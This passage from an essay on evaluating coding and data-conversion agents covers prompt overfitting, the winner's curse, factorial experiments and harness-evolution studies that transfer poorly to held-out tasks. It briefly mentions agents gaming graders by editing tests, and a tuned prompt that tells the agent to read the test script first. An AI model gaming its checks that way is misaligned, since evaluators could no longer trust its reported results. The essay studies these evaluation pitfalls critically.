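|---|---|---|
| Majnik2025 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Lee2025 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Zhang2025 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Chen2024 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Sosa2024 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Allen2P, Hasnain2024 and Zhong2025 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
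| Total | 11 of 48 | 11 of 48 |

The average score can rise while few runs succeed completely, because a run has to get everything right. Each run involves about 26 rated decisions, so at 91% it still contains two or three faults. If every decision had the same independent chance of being right, 0.91<sup>26</sup>, or about 9%, of runs would have no faults. At 76%, less than 0.1% would. For half of all runs to have no faults, agents would have to get 97.4% of decisions right. These percentages are only illustrative, because real faults cluster in difficult datasets and the outcome checks cover different things from the rubric. But the same arithmetic applies to any score that requires a long series of passes.

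The outcome checks can also reject a defensible choice. All six later runs on Lee2025 failed only the trial-length check, because they used longer time steps than the reference. In the three Codex runs the steps were three times as long, which may be fine for predicting a mouse's position. In one Claude Code run they were about 28 times as long, which probably loses too much detail for many other uses. If Zhang and Branson had left trial length out of the score for Lee2025, as they did for Majnik2025, the totals would be 14 successes with the original setup and 17 with the new one.

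The better definitions of missing data could hardly raise the total, because Zhang and Branson had apparently never failed a run for those missing categories. Their original 11 successes include a Claude Code run on Chen2024 that failed the check on the number of classes.

Some of the other failures were serious, and a few had moved from one agent to the other. On Zhong2025, Codex originally discarded most of the neurons. In the later runs, Codex kept them all, but two of the three Claude Code runs kept only 4.3%, even though agents no longer had to copy the paper's processing. On Zhang2025, two later Codex runs kept about eight times too many neurons, much as Claude Code had originally. On Hasnain2024, four of the six later runs converted only 12 of the 44 sessions, compared with one of the six original runs.

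Two results of 11 out of 48 also don't prove that nothing changed. If the runs were independent, the true success rate could have risen or fallen by up to about 17 percentage points. The actual uncertainty is probably larger, because runs on the same dataset tend to succeed or fail together.

### How to separate the three requirements

Zhang and Branson tested the worksheet, the cross-source check and the pilot run together with the rest of the workflow, so their results can't show which requirement helped or whether one of them did harm.

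A factorial experiment would separate them by testing every combination. With three requirements, each on or off, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 prompts. Suppose such an experiment gave these results, which are invented:

| Worksheet | Cross-source check | Pilot run | Acceptable decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 78% |
| on | off | off | 79% |
| off | on | off | 84% |
| off | off | on | 79% |
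| on | on | off | 88% |
| on | off | on | 80% |
| off | on | on | 85% |
| on | on | on | 89% |

The four prompts with a cross-source check average 86.5% and the four without it average 79%, so the check adds 7.5 points. The same calculation gives 2.5 points for the worksheet and 1 for the pilot. Every run contributes to all three estimates, so the design needs fewer runs than three separate experiments would.

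The worksheet and the cross-source check also interact. In the table, the worksheet adds 4 points with the check but only 1 without it, perhaps because the agent needs somewhere to write down the discrepancies. Removing one requirement at a time from the full prompt would not reveal this interaction. The losses would be 4, 9 and 1 points, which add up to 14, although the three requirements together add only 11.

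In a real version, all eight prompts should define the variables the same way and describe the same grading. A prompt that omits a component would have to omit all of it, so a prompt without a pilot couldn't ask for a converted sample. The cross-source check is harder to isolate because its table of discrepancies is part of the worksheet. Prompts with the check but no worksheet could ask for that table in a separate file.

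With eight datasets, two agents and three repeats, the experiment would need 384 runs. People or judges should also record the type of each error. A cross-source check should reduce mistakes about fields such as `bp.R`, while a pilot should mainly prevent crashes and wasted full runs. If the check reduced only crashes, the explanation for why it works would be wrong, even if the average score went up.

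### Context files made no measurable difference

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) compared agents with and without context files such as `AGENTS.md` on ordinary programming. The tasks were 17 real changes to three Python projects, graded by tests that the agents never saw. Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6) attempted 15 of the tasks and Codex (with GPT-5.5) attempted all 17, three times in each condition, for 288 graded runs.

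| Context | Claude Code, runs passed | Codex, runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The whole file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| A set of wiki pages to look up | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. From the spread of the results, Khatri estimates that any effect is smaller than 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, but warns that the experiment was too small to establish this firmly. In simulations, a design of this size detected a true 30-point difference only 57% of the time. Most tasks either always passed or always failed, whatever the context, so only a few could reveal an effect.

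Reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks, and running the same 17 tasks more often would help much less. This is also a problem for a factorial experiment on data conversion, whose eight datasets may be too few however many times the agents convert them.

Khatri examined runs that had failed only a few tests and found mistakes in design and execution rather than missing knowledge about the project. In one task, the program had to renew an access token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that waited for a request to fail and then tried again. Nothing in the project's context file would have prevented this.

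The files may still have saved time. One project's file includes a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with it, and the average attempt was about 10 minutes shorter with the file. But these figures come from only a handful of tasks, so the saving could be due to chance. Codex took about the same time in all three conditions.

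### RigorBench found better planning and better results

In *RigorBench*, Madiraju and Madiraju (2026) tested guidance closer to a structured prompt. Their own framework, Agent-Rigor, leads the agent through six phases and makes it write a plan before it changes any code. They compared it with two other frameworks and a plain agent on 100 tasks, with about 410 runs in total. All four used Gemini 3.5 Flash.

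| | Process score | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Agent-Skills | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Superpowers | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Agent-Rigor | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The process score combines seven measures, including planning, testing and recovery from errors. On planning alone, Agent-Rigor scored 0.82 and the others averaged 0.25. This is close to circular, since part of the planning score depends on whether the agent creates a plan file, which Agent-Rigor requires. The agents barely improved at testing their work, with the score for how much of the new code they tested rising from 0.05 to 0.13.

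The outcome score also rose, and it is more informative because it measures whether the result works. Agent-Rigor used an average of 37,400 tokens per task, compared with 42,500 for the plain agent. Madiraju and Madiraju attribute the difference to fewer failed repairs. They set the tasks and scoring rules before they ran Agent-Rigor, which gives some protection against bias, though they designed both the framework and the benchmark.

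The evidence that better discipline caused the better results is weaker. Agent-Skills and Superpowers both scored 0.06 to 0.08 higher than the plain agent on outcomes but about the same on process. Among Agent-Rigor's runs, the process score barely correlated with success (*r* = 0.12). Differences in task difficulty could hide a real link, and so could too little variation in process scores, if nearly every run had a decent plan. But something else in the framework may have improved the results instead.

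Planning could also lower scores. On a routine website login task, the plain agent wrote a familiar solution and scored 0.82, while Agent-Rigor scored 0.53.

### Skills for web development lowered scores slightly

A skill is a reusable set of instructions for a certain kind of work, such as building pages with the React library. In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) tested 31 public skills on 50 web projects. Each project has 20 tasks that build on one another, and the agent gets two attempts at each task. Yang and Fan matched skills to projects by hand, which gave 117 suitable pairs, and ran each pair three times with four models.

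A skill also makes the prompt longer, and length alone might worsen a model's performance. To test this, Yang and Fan replaced each skill with an irrelevant one of about the same length. The table shows the change in the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Effect of the matching skill | Part due to length | Part due to content | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 | 72% |
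| Qwen3 Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 | 394% |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 | 74% |

The average loss is small, and for GPT-5.1 it could be chance. For Sonnet and Qwen, most or all of it comes from the added length. The effects of content are about one point in either direction, which is too small to draw conclusions from, given that Sonnet's average score without any skill varied by 4.4 points between repeats. Still, the extra text clearly brought no average benefit, and it used many more tokens.

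In one example, a skill's reasonable advice led to a failure. The task was to add a form for writing a blog post. Sonnet gave the form's heading and its button the same text, "Create Blog", so the test couldn't tell them apart. Without a skill, Sonnet renamed the button "Submit" on its second attempt and passed. With the skill, which recommends that a button's label name the action, it chose "Create Blog Post". That label was arguably better for users than "Submit", but it still contained the words the test was searching for, so the attempt failed and the project ended at the fourth task.

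Yang and Fan then took five pairs in which the skill had helped and removed one part of the skill at a time. The complete skills raised the score by 5.1 points. By their estimate, lists of things to avoid raised it by 3.1 points, general rules had no effect, and code examples lowered it by 0.7. The examples took up nearly a quarter of the input tokens. Their effect depended heavily on the model: they raised DeepSeek's score by 8.3 points and lowered Sonnet's by 15.3. These estimates are rough and can't be applied to skills in general, because they come from only five pairs, all chosen because the skill had worked.

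Their length control would also suit an experiment on worksheets and pilots. The maximal prompt for data conversion is almost 4,000 words longer than the minimal one, so a fair comparison should include a prompt padded with irrelevant instructions.

### TSFLab depended on every component

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TSFLAB*, report much larger effects. TSFLab is a collection of resources for research on time series forecasting, which means predicting quantities such as electricity demand from past values. It works with any coding agent and has three main components for doing research:

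- a guide with general instructions and 17 task-specific procedures
- reference cards that describe forecasting methods and datasets
- a program that runs experiments under the same rules each time

Shen and colleagues asked Codex, with the small model GPT-6 Luna, to reproduce the results of four forecasting papers that had no official code. Codex made three attempts at each paper. They then removed TSFLab's components one at a time, and also ran the agent without TSFLab.

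| Setup | Attempts completed | Hours per completed attempt | Tokens per completed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TSFLab | 12 of 12 | 1.96 | 0.43 million |
| No guide | 3 of 12 | 5.73 | 1.13 million |
| No reference cards | 8 of 12 | 2.08 | 0.44 million |
| No experiment program | 5 of 12 | 2.24 | 0.53 million |
| No TSFLab | 8 of 12 | 3.50 | 0.71 million |

The costs include failed attempts, which is why the version without the guide looks so expensive. The drops to 3 and 5 are too large to be due to chance, although the drop to 8 might be. Without the guide, agents wrote their own code for loading data, and in every rejected attempt they split one standard dataset into training and test periods at the wrong points. Without the experiment program, agents made evaluation errors, such as adjusting a method while looking at its test scores.

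The agent did worse without the guide than with no TSFLab at all, completing 3 attempts instead of 8. With 12 attempts each, this could be chance. It might also be an interaction, in which cards and tools confuse an agent that has no instructions for using them. A factorial experiment could settle this, but removing components one at a time can't.

Starting from existing code did not always help either. With TFB, a well-known forecasting framework, the agent completed 7 attempts, one fewer than when it started from an empty directory. With the full TSFLab, changing the agent made little difference. Codex with the larger GPT-6 Sol completed all 12 attempts, and Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 completed 11.

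### Why the results might disagree

These studies used different models, tasks and scores, and none was designed to explain the others' results. The explanations that follow are therefore interpretation.

Guidance seems to help most when it contains a fact the agent needs and would otherwise get wrong. TSFLab's guide specified how to divide the data, and the revised neuroscience prompt specified which categories to use. The context files also contained useful facts, but the agents in that study failed for other reasons. Data conversion depends on many small facts scattered across papers, code and files, so guidance may help more with it than with the average programming task. But a procedure can only help the agent find such facts, and the agents with the maximal prompt still missed many of them.

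The model's existing ability also matters. If it already does a task well, instructions mostly add text to read and habits to follow. In the web development study, the skills lowered scores most consistently on the easiest tasks, where the four models lost between 4.0 and 10.7 points. A skill that helped one model on a given project also did not tend to help another. A step-by-step procedure written for an older model may therefore hinder a newer one, so it makes sense to repeat the comparison with a short prompt whenever the model changes.

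It may also matter whether software carries out a rule or the agent merely reads it. TSFLab's experiment program divides the data and computes the scores itself, so an agent that uses it doesn't have to remember how to do either. The neuroscience prompt leaves the worksheet, the cross-source check and the reviews to the agent. When a rule is precise enough to write as code, running that code is probably more reliable than adding another paragraph to the prompt.

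## How a prompt becomes fitted to the data it was written on

People usually write a long prompt by running the agent, looking at what went wrong, changing the instructions and running it again. The tasks whose results they see along the way are the development data, and tasks that had no influence on the prompt are held-out data. Prompt overfitting is the part of the gain from adjusting the prompt that appears on development data but not on held-out data. If a new prompt adds 10 points on development data and 4 on held-out data, the other 6 are overfitting.

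Suppose the `speed` field in `mouse7.mat` holds raw counts from the wheel sensor, and 80 counts correspond to one centimetre per second. An agent mistakes the counts for centimetres per second, so the user adds the rule "Divide `speed` by 80" to the prompt. The next conversion is correct. But if another laboratory's `speed` field is already in centimetres per second, the same rule makes every value 80 times too small.

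Three other problems can also make a benchmark score misleadingly high:

| Problem | Where the advantage lies | What would remove it on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt overfitting | in the instructions | a prompt written without seeing the tasks |
| Test answers in the training data | in the model, which has memorised answers | a model that never saw the answers |
| Training a model for a benchmark | in the model, which has practised similar tasks | a model without that practice |
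| Gaming the grader | in what the agent does during the run, such as editing the tests | a grader that the agent cannot influence |

A prompt can overfit even if the model has never seen the tasks and the agent follows its instructions honestly. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) describes overfitting as a much more serious problem for agent benchmarks than having test answers in the training data, because a developer can build knowledge of the test tasks directly into the agent. In principle, an agent that only looks up stored answers could score 100% on many benchmarks.

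### Choosing the luckiest prompt

A prompt's score can be too high even if nothing in its wording suits the development data. Suppose someone writes 20 equally good prompts and tests each of them once on 50 tasks. Whatever the prompt, every task has a 60% chance of success. All the prompts should score about 60%, but chance spreads the scores out, with a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 6.9 percentage points.

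The highest of 20 such scores is, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring prompt will score about 60 + 1.87 × 6.9 ≈ 73%. If its author runs it again, its expected score is 60%, the same as the others'.

| Equally good prompts tried | Average best score, 50 tasks | Average best score, 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 64% | 61% |
| 5 | 68% | 63% |
| 20 | 73% | 64% |
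| 50 | 76% | 65% |

According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), the default practice is to try several prompts on a small development set and report the best prompt's score. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in simulations and prompt-tuning experiments that this score can be too optimistic, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. It can even change the conclusion about whether a tuned system beats the default one.

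In practice, some prompts really are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the rest. When the candidates are compared on fresh tasks, the winner's score is too high by an average of

(1 − *h*²) × *σ* × *κ*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the measured scores, *h*² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and *κ* is 1.87 for 20 candidates. Suppose the 20 prompts have true success rates that average 60% and vary with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, as much as the noise does. Then *h*² is 0.5 and *σ* is 9.8 points. The winner scores about 78% on average, but its true rate is about 69%. Choosing it was worthwhile, because it beats the average prompt by 9 points. The mistake would be to report 78%.

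The same bias arises when someone changes one sentence at a time and keeps every change that seems to help. If a change lowers the true success rate by 5 points and the measured difference has a standard error of 5 points, the change will still appear to help about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured gain averages 2.6 points, which is 7.6 points above the true effect.

The inflation is smaller when most tasks are nearly certain to pass or fail. If 25 of the 50 tasks always succeed, 15 always fail and 10 have an even chance, the average is still 60%, but the best of 20 equally good prompts scores about 66% instead of 73%.

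Real coding tasks seem to behave somewhat like this. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares two identical runs of one model on 980 web development tasks, and 113 of them (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other. If every task had a 60% chance of success, the results would have differed on 48% of them (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). At the observed rate, the best of 20 equally good prompts on 50 tasks would gain about 6 points from luck instead of 13. This estimate is probably too low, because the differing results were clustered, with up to seven in a single project.

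Even on a large benchmark, a small gain can be due to chance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues in which scores from single runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Many reported improvements are only 2 or 3 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports from the same experiment that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

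More runs on the same 50 tasks solve only part of the problem, because a prompt can also happen to suit those tasks unusually well. It will then keep doing well on them however often its author repeats the test. A small set of tasks can also hide a real difference between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts both scored 66.7% on 24 development examples but differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out ones.

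*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that prompt engineering needs separate data to keep the choice of prompt from biasing the final estimate, even though the model learns nothing from the development examples.

### A prompt doesn't show how its author chose it

Researchers often publish their full prompts so that readers can judge how much tuning went into them. In *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026), AI researcher Tom Silver shows that a published prompt can reveal little about its tuning. He had GPT-4.1 attempt 10 planning problems from a collection called Miconic. He repeatedly changed one prompt until the model solved 80% of the problems, and another until it solved only 30%.

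One of the two prompts addresses the model as an AI planner, tells it to work through the plan step by step and includes an example of the answer format. The other, which scored 80%, asks the model to narrate a story in which each action unfolds, and then to summarise the plan. Silver writes that, as a reviewer, he could not have told how much either prompt had been tuned or how much difference the tuning had made.

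With only 10 problems, chance could produce this gap. If every problem had a 55% chance of success under any wording, the best and worst of a dozen prompts would differ by about 50 points on average. Silver doesn't report how many versions he tried, and he didn't test the two prompts on other problems. So the story prompt may be no better than the other one, and a reader who saw only the prompt and its 80% score couldn't tell.

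Silver objects to what he calls prompt fiddling, which is changing a prompt to raise its score on a test set that is supposed to be held out. He does not object to prompt engineering in general. He fiddled with the prompt deliberately for the demonstration, but in a long project it can happen through small changes that each seem harmless.

### Rules that repair particular failures

A prompt can also overfit when its author responds to each of the agent's failures by adding a rule against it, as with dividing `speed` by 80. *TextReg* (2026) describes the same pattern in automatically tuned prompts, which often grow longer and accumulate narrow instructions that suit particular examples.

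A longer prompt can fit its development data more closely because it has room for more special cases. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that a prompt's performance carries over to new examples when the development examples greatly outnumber the words or word fragments in the prompt. When the prompt is long relative to the number of examples, its performance may not carry over. Zhang and Branson's maximal prompt has about 5,400 words and was developed mainly on one dataset, so the proof doesn't guarantee that its performance will carry over. The proof doesn't show that the prompt overfitted either, because it has to cover the worst possible cases.

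An author may also credit a rule for an improvement that happened by chance. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake in a third of its runs. Even if the author changes nothing, the next three runs will all avoid it about 30% of the time, since (2/3)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.30. An author who saw those three runs just after adding a useless rule would probably keep the rule. Most of the errors in the neuroscience study also varied from run to run.

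### Why other datasets in the same benchmark can gain too

Trying the prompt on another dataset from the same benchmark will expose an overfitted rule such as "Divide `speed` by 80", but it can miss rules that suit the benchmark as a whole.

Zhang and Branson's eight datasets all contain mouse recordings, which the agent must convert into the same data structure for the same decoder. The same program checks the same five statistics for every dataset. The same two people wrote the reference solutions, so their preferences probably recur from one dataset to the next. The datasets also share traps, such as missing video frames and trials with no response. A prompt author who learns how to satisfy the grader on one dataset has therefore learned something about the other seven.

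Three imaginary rules show the difference:

| Rule | Dataset it was written on | Other datasets in the benchmark | Outside work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide `speed` by 80 | helps | can do harm | can do harm |
| Put missing values in a category of their own | helps | often helps, because the reference solutions sometimes do this | depends on what the user needs |
| Compare the range of each variable with the range in the paper | helps | helps | helps wherever there is a paper |

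The rule about missing values and the rule about ranges could both raise scores throughout the benchmark, so we can't distinguish them using results from the other seven datasets. We would need tasks with a different output format and a different grader. The author thought of both rules while looking at one dataset, but that doesn't matter because general advice can come from a single example.

Some rules fail even within the benchmark. "Keep every neuron" would have prevented Codex's worst error on Zhong2025, but it would have encouraged Claude Code's mistake on Zhang2025, which was keeping far too many neurons.

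*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tested a tuned prompt on 500 tasks, none of which shared a topic with the tasks used for tuning. The tuned prompt scored 0.079 higher than the original, so it had not merely absorbed facts about particular topics. But the same scoring formula was used for tuning and testing, so the gain may partly reflect what that formula rewards.

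Fitting a prompt to a benchmark is fine for someone whose job needs exactly the format and decoder that the benchmark uses. It becomes a problem when people take the score as evidence of how the prompt will perform on other work.

### Matching the held-out data to the claim

Kapoor and colleagues similarly argued in July 2024 that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out data should differ from the development data. They distinguished four levels of generality and checked whether 17 agent benchmarks held out the right kind of data. The examples in the third column apply their scheme to a prompt for data conversion.

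| Intended generality | What to hold out | Example for data conversion | Benchmarks with suitable held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, under fixed conditions | similar examples | more sessions from the same experiment | 1 of 1 |
| One task, under changing conditions | examples that differ from the development data | the same conversion for other laboratories' recordings | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one field | whole tasks | other kinds of work with neuroscience data | 1 of 8 |
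| Tasks in any field | whole fields | work outside neuroscience | 0 of 2 |

Just 5 of the 17 benchmarks qualified, even counting those whose developers had only announced that they would add such data.

Their main example was WebArena, a benchmark with 812 tasks on copies of six websites, including Reddit and Wikipedia. The leading agent at the time, STeP, completed 35.8% of the tasks, more than twice the score of the best agent in the original WebArena paper and over 10 percentage points ahead of the next-best agent.

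STeP's lead came partly from fixed procedures that its developers had written for WebArena's tasks. Several Reddit tasks require the agent to open a user's profile. STeP did this by adding `/user/` and the user's name to the site's address, which stops working if the site changes its addresses. One task can involve dozens of such procedures, so even rare failures add up. If each procedure had a 1% chance of failing, a task that used 30 of them would fail 26% of the time.

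Kapoor and colleagues expected STeP to do drastically worse on unfamiliar websites, although they didn't test this. They thought its design suited its developers' goal of combining procedures for tasks known in advance. The score was misleading only for people who read it as a measure of the agent's performance on the web in general. In their view, benchmark developers should prevent such shortcuts, because this is much easier than inspecting every agent.

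### The original neuroscience prompt

Zhang and Branson disclose that they developed the maximal prompt mainly on Zhong2025, using older versions of Claude Code, before they scored any runs. They had no scores to compare, so they are unlikely to have picked a prompt because it scored well by luck. The other seven datasets were largely held out from the original prompt's development.

The prompt had no visible advantage on Zhong2025 itself. None of the six runs there passed every outcome check, and Codex discarded most of the neurons in all three of its runs. The mice ran through a virtual corridor in which some cues predicted a reward, and Codex chose which neurons to keep by a different rule each time:

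| Codex run | Neurons it kept | Share of the reference number | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in visual areas, if they responded in the corridor and were selective enough | 7.4% | *concerning* |
| 2 | if their activity differed between rewarded and unrewarded corridors, plus some linked to predicting the reward | 8.7% | *concerning* |
| 3 | if their activity differed between stimuli, leaving out the primary and lateral visual areas | 2.5% | *incorrect* |

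All three Claude Code runs kept the full population. This may be because the prompt was developed with Claude Code, but Claude Code also kept far too many neurons on Zhang2025, so it may simply have tended to leave neurons in.

Poor results on the development dataset don't rule out overfitting, because they don't show how the agents would have done there with a prompt developed elsewhere. Zhong2025 could be a hard dataset on which the prompt helped a great deal. Here is an invented example:

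| | Acceptable decisions, short prompt | Acceptable decisions, long prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development dataset | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Average of the other seven | 84% | 88% | 4 points |

The development dataset still has the lower score, but its gain is five times as large. Anyone can look for this pattern by comparing each dataset's gain from the minimal to the maximal prompt, because Zhang and Branson ran both prompts on all eight datasets and released the ratings for every run. With three runs per agent on each dataset, however, only a large difference would stand out.

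The count of fully successful runs also doesn't show partial gains. All six runs on Zhong2025 failed the check on the number of classes, so a prompt that greatly improved their other decisions would probably still have produced no fully successful runs.

A change of model could hide overfitting too. If Zhang and Branson wrote a rule to correct a habit of an older Claude Code, the rule may do nothing for Opus 4.6, which may not have that habit, or for Codex, which never had it. The mistakes Codex would make may also not have appeared in the older versions. The instruction to match the paper's processing may even have encouraged Codex to discard neurons on Zhong2025, the dataset Zhang and Branson were working with.

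Finally, if the prompt suits the benchmark as a whole, all eight datasets could benefit and Zhong2025 would not stand out. Most of the workflow looks general, since any data conversion could include a comparison of sources or a small test run. A few details are more specific. For example, the worksheet template has a line for the reward rate, which suits Zhong2025 but does not apply to a recording without rewards. That line probably does little harm, but it shows how an author's first dataset can leave traces in a prompt.

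### The revised prompt has no held-out test

The evidence for the revised prompt is weaker, because Zhang and Branson wrote it after studying failures across the benchmark and then scored it on the same eight datasets. Studying the failures had made all eight development data, so no held-out result supports the gain or the 91% score of the best combination of prompt and model.

Some of the changes respond directly to observed errors. For example, the instruction to match the paper's processing only "when applicable" addresses the discarded neurons on Zhong2025. It is also sensible general advice and may well help with other data. But it did not reliably prevent the error even on Zhong2025, where two of the later runs still discarded most of the neurons.

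The more explicit variable definitions cannot be reused directly on other datasets, because each one describes a particular dataset. With the older models, Zhang and Branson tested the revised prompt only on the five datasets whose definitions had changed substantially. These were the datasets where new definitions were most likely to help. The comparison leaves out the other three, where any improvement would have had to come mostly from the general changes.

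Telling an agent exactly which categories to produce is legitimate, and a user who knows them should do so. But Zhang and Branson could see from 48 scored runs which definitions agents had misunderstood. A researcher with a ninth dataset would have to write the definitions without such runs to learn from, and would probably leave some of them unclear.

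## What happens on tasks the prompt was not tuned on

Zhang and Branson's revised prompt has no held-out test, and few people who tune a prompt by hand keep records of every version. Better evidence comes from harness evolution, in which a program does the tuning. The program runs an agent on a set of tasks and gives the results to a language model, which edits the agent's prompt, tools or control code. The program then scores the new version and repeats the process, usually keeping the version with the highest score. The search may take only a few rounds, and it leaves a record of every version. Researchers can run the final version on new tasks and measure how much of the gain remains.

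A program that tuned a prompt only on `mouse7.mat` would be just as likely to keep "Divide `speed` by 80" as to keep a rule that helps everywhere, because both raise the score on that file.

Harness evolution differs from tuning by hand. The program often changes code as well as instructions, needs tasks with automatic scoring, and usually starts from a very bare agent, which leaves easy improvements to find. A neuroscientist tuning a prompt by hand can recognise that a rule applies to only one laboratory's data, and Zhang and Branson revised their prompt by studying errors, without choosing among scored versions. Harness evolution experiments can therefore show how tuning goes wrong, but not how much a particular handwritten prompt has overfitted.

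### No average gain on 34 new tasks

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, first posted in July 2026) tested a method called Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks for agents. The starting harness gave the model one tool, for running commands.

In one experiment, AHE searched on all 89 tasks and was scored on those same tasks. In another, it learned from 45 training tasks, used 10 validation tasks to choose the best version, and was scored on the remaining 34. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in a single attempt, averaged over two runs.

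| Model | 89 tasks, original harness | 89 tasks, after searching on them | 34 test tasks, original harness | 34 test tasks, after searching on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.9 | 78.6 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.9 | 57.4 | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| Average | 67.6 | 69.7 | 63.2 | 63.2 |

Doubling the rounds from five to ten did not help Opus on the test tasks either. Wang and colleagues see a strong tendency to overfit, but the average gain on the searched tasks was only 2.1 points, so there was little gain to lose on the test tasks.

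If a task counts as solved when any of the search's five rounds solved it, the average rises from 67.6% to 79.0%. But five rounds give the agent five attempts at each task, so Wang and colleagues compared the search with other ways of using five attempts.

| Method | Solved, with tests to identify a correct attempt | Solved, without tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 67.6% | 68.2% |
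| Five separate attempts, original harness | 82.0% | 72.3% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 87.1% | 69.3% |
| Harness evolution | 79.0% | 67.4% |

Five attempts with the original harness solved more tasks than five rounds of editing it, even though the comparison slightly favoured harness evolution by leaving out the resources used for editing.

The column without tests is more relevant to data conversion, where no test can identify a correct result. In that column, the model gained about 4 points by choosing among five separate attempts itself. Harness evolution, which had to rely on the model's own judgement of its runs, lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%.

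Wang and colleagues also examined the edits in a variant that adapts the harness to one task at a time. Many edits stored the solution to an earlier problem, such as which version of a program to install. This saved time, but a competent agent could often have found this information within a single run. Agents failed the hardest tasks for other reasons, and the growing prompt gave the model more to read.

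This variant worked much better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover. It raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 for Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Terra, compared with repeated attempts under a fixed harness. Much of the gain came from tools the agents wrote, such as one for comparing two screens. But every game had its own harness, so these results don't show whether a harness developed on one game helps with another.

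### A prompt with lessons for particular tasks

In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (July 2026), Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi compared three optimizers on hard tasks from an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. GEPA rewrote only the prompt, Meta Harness edited the code, and RELAI-VCL could change both. Each had 200 runs to improve the same GPT-5.5 agent on 12 tasks. The researchers then added ten new tasks and ran every task twice.

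The paper reports scores for the 12 tuned tasks and for all 22 tasks together. Subtracting the first from the second gives the scores on the 10 new tasks.

| Agent | 12 tuned tasks | All 22 tasks | Ten new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5% | 56.8% | 50% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 35% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 70% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 65% |

GEPA's prompt did better than the original on the tuned tasks and worse on the new ones. With only 20 runs on the new tasks, the drop from 10 successes to 7 could easily be chance. The prompt's text is better evidence of overfitting, because it grew from 5 lines to 103 and included three lessons named after tuning tasks. The lesson on setting up a web server tells the agent to read the test script first and suggests where to put `hello.html`.

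Meta Harness made general repairs, such as recognising more reliably when a command has finished. It gained least on the tuned tasks but did best on the ten new ones, where it succeeded in 14 runs. RELAI-VCL, which rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve, succeeded in 13. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, who work for the company that makes RELAI-VCL, report that it transferred best. It did score highest across all 22 tasks, but that score includes the tuned tasks and can hide how well a method does on new ones.

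Each optimizer then got another 200 runs, with all 22 tasks available for tuning. GEPA's score rose to 72.7%, and its prompt grew to 195 lines, including two more lessons for named tasks. The ten tasks were now development data too, so the recovery doesn't show how the prompt would do on new tasks.

### Searches whose gains carried over

The best evidence that tuning can transfer is in *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026). Their method, HarnessCompass, searched on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and they tested the result on the other 450. All the agents used GPT-5.4.

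| Harness | 50 search tasks | Gain | 450 held-out tasks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.0% | | 51.6% | |
| AHE, 20 rounds | 63.0% | 9.0 points | 54.7% | 3.1 points |
| HarnessCompass, 5 rounds | 66.0% | 12.0 points | 60.4% | 8.8 points |

AHE kept about a third of its gain on the held-out tasks, while HarnessCompass kept nearly three quarters. With 450 tasks, scoring noise is unlikely to explain a gain of 8.8 points but could explain one of 3.1 points.

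HarnessCompass differs from AHE in three ways. It bans edits that mention a particular task, test or piece of the project's code, and every rule must state when it applies. Before writing a rule, the editing model has to ask: "Would this still help a task from a library I have never seen?" HarnessCompass also asks the agent what made the harness hard to use, and checks the answers against the record of the run. Finally, it edits instructions and code separately, then merges the useful changes. Zhang and colleagues added these features one at a time:

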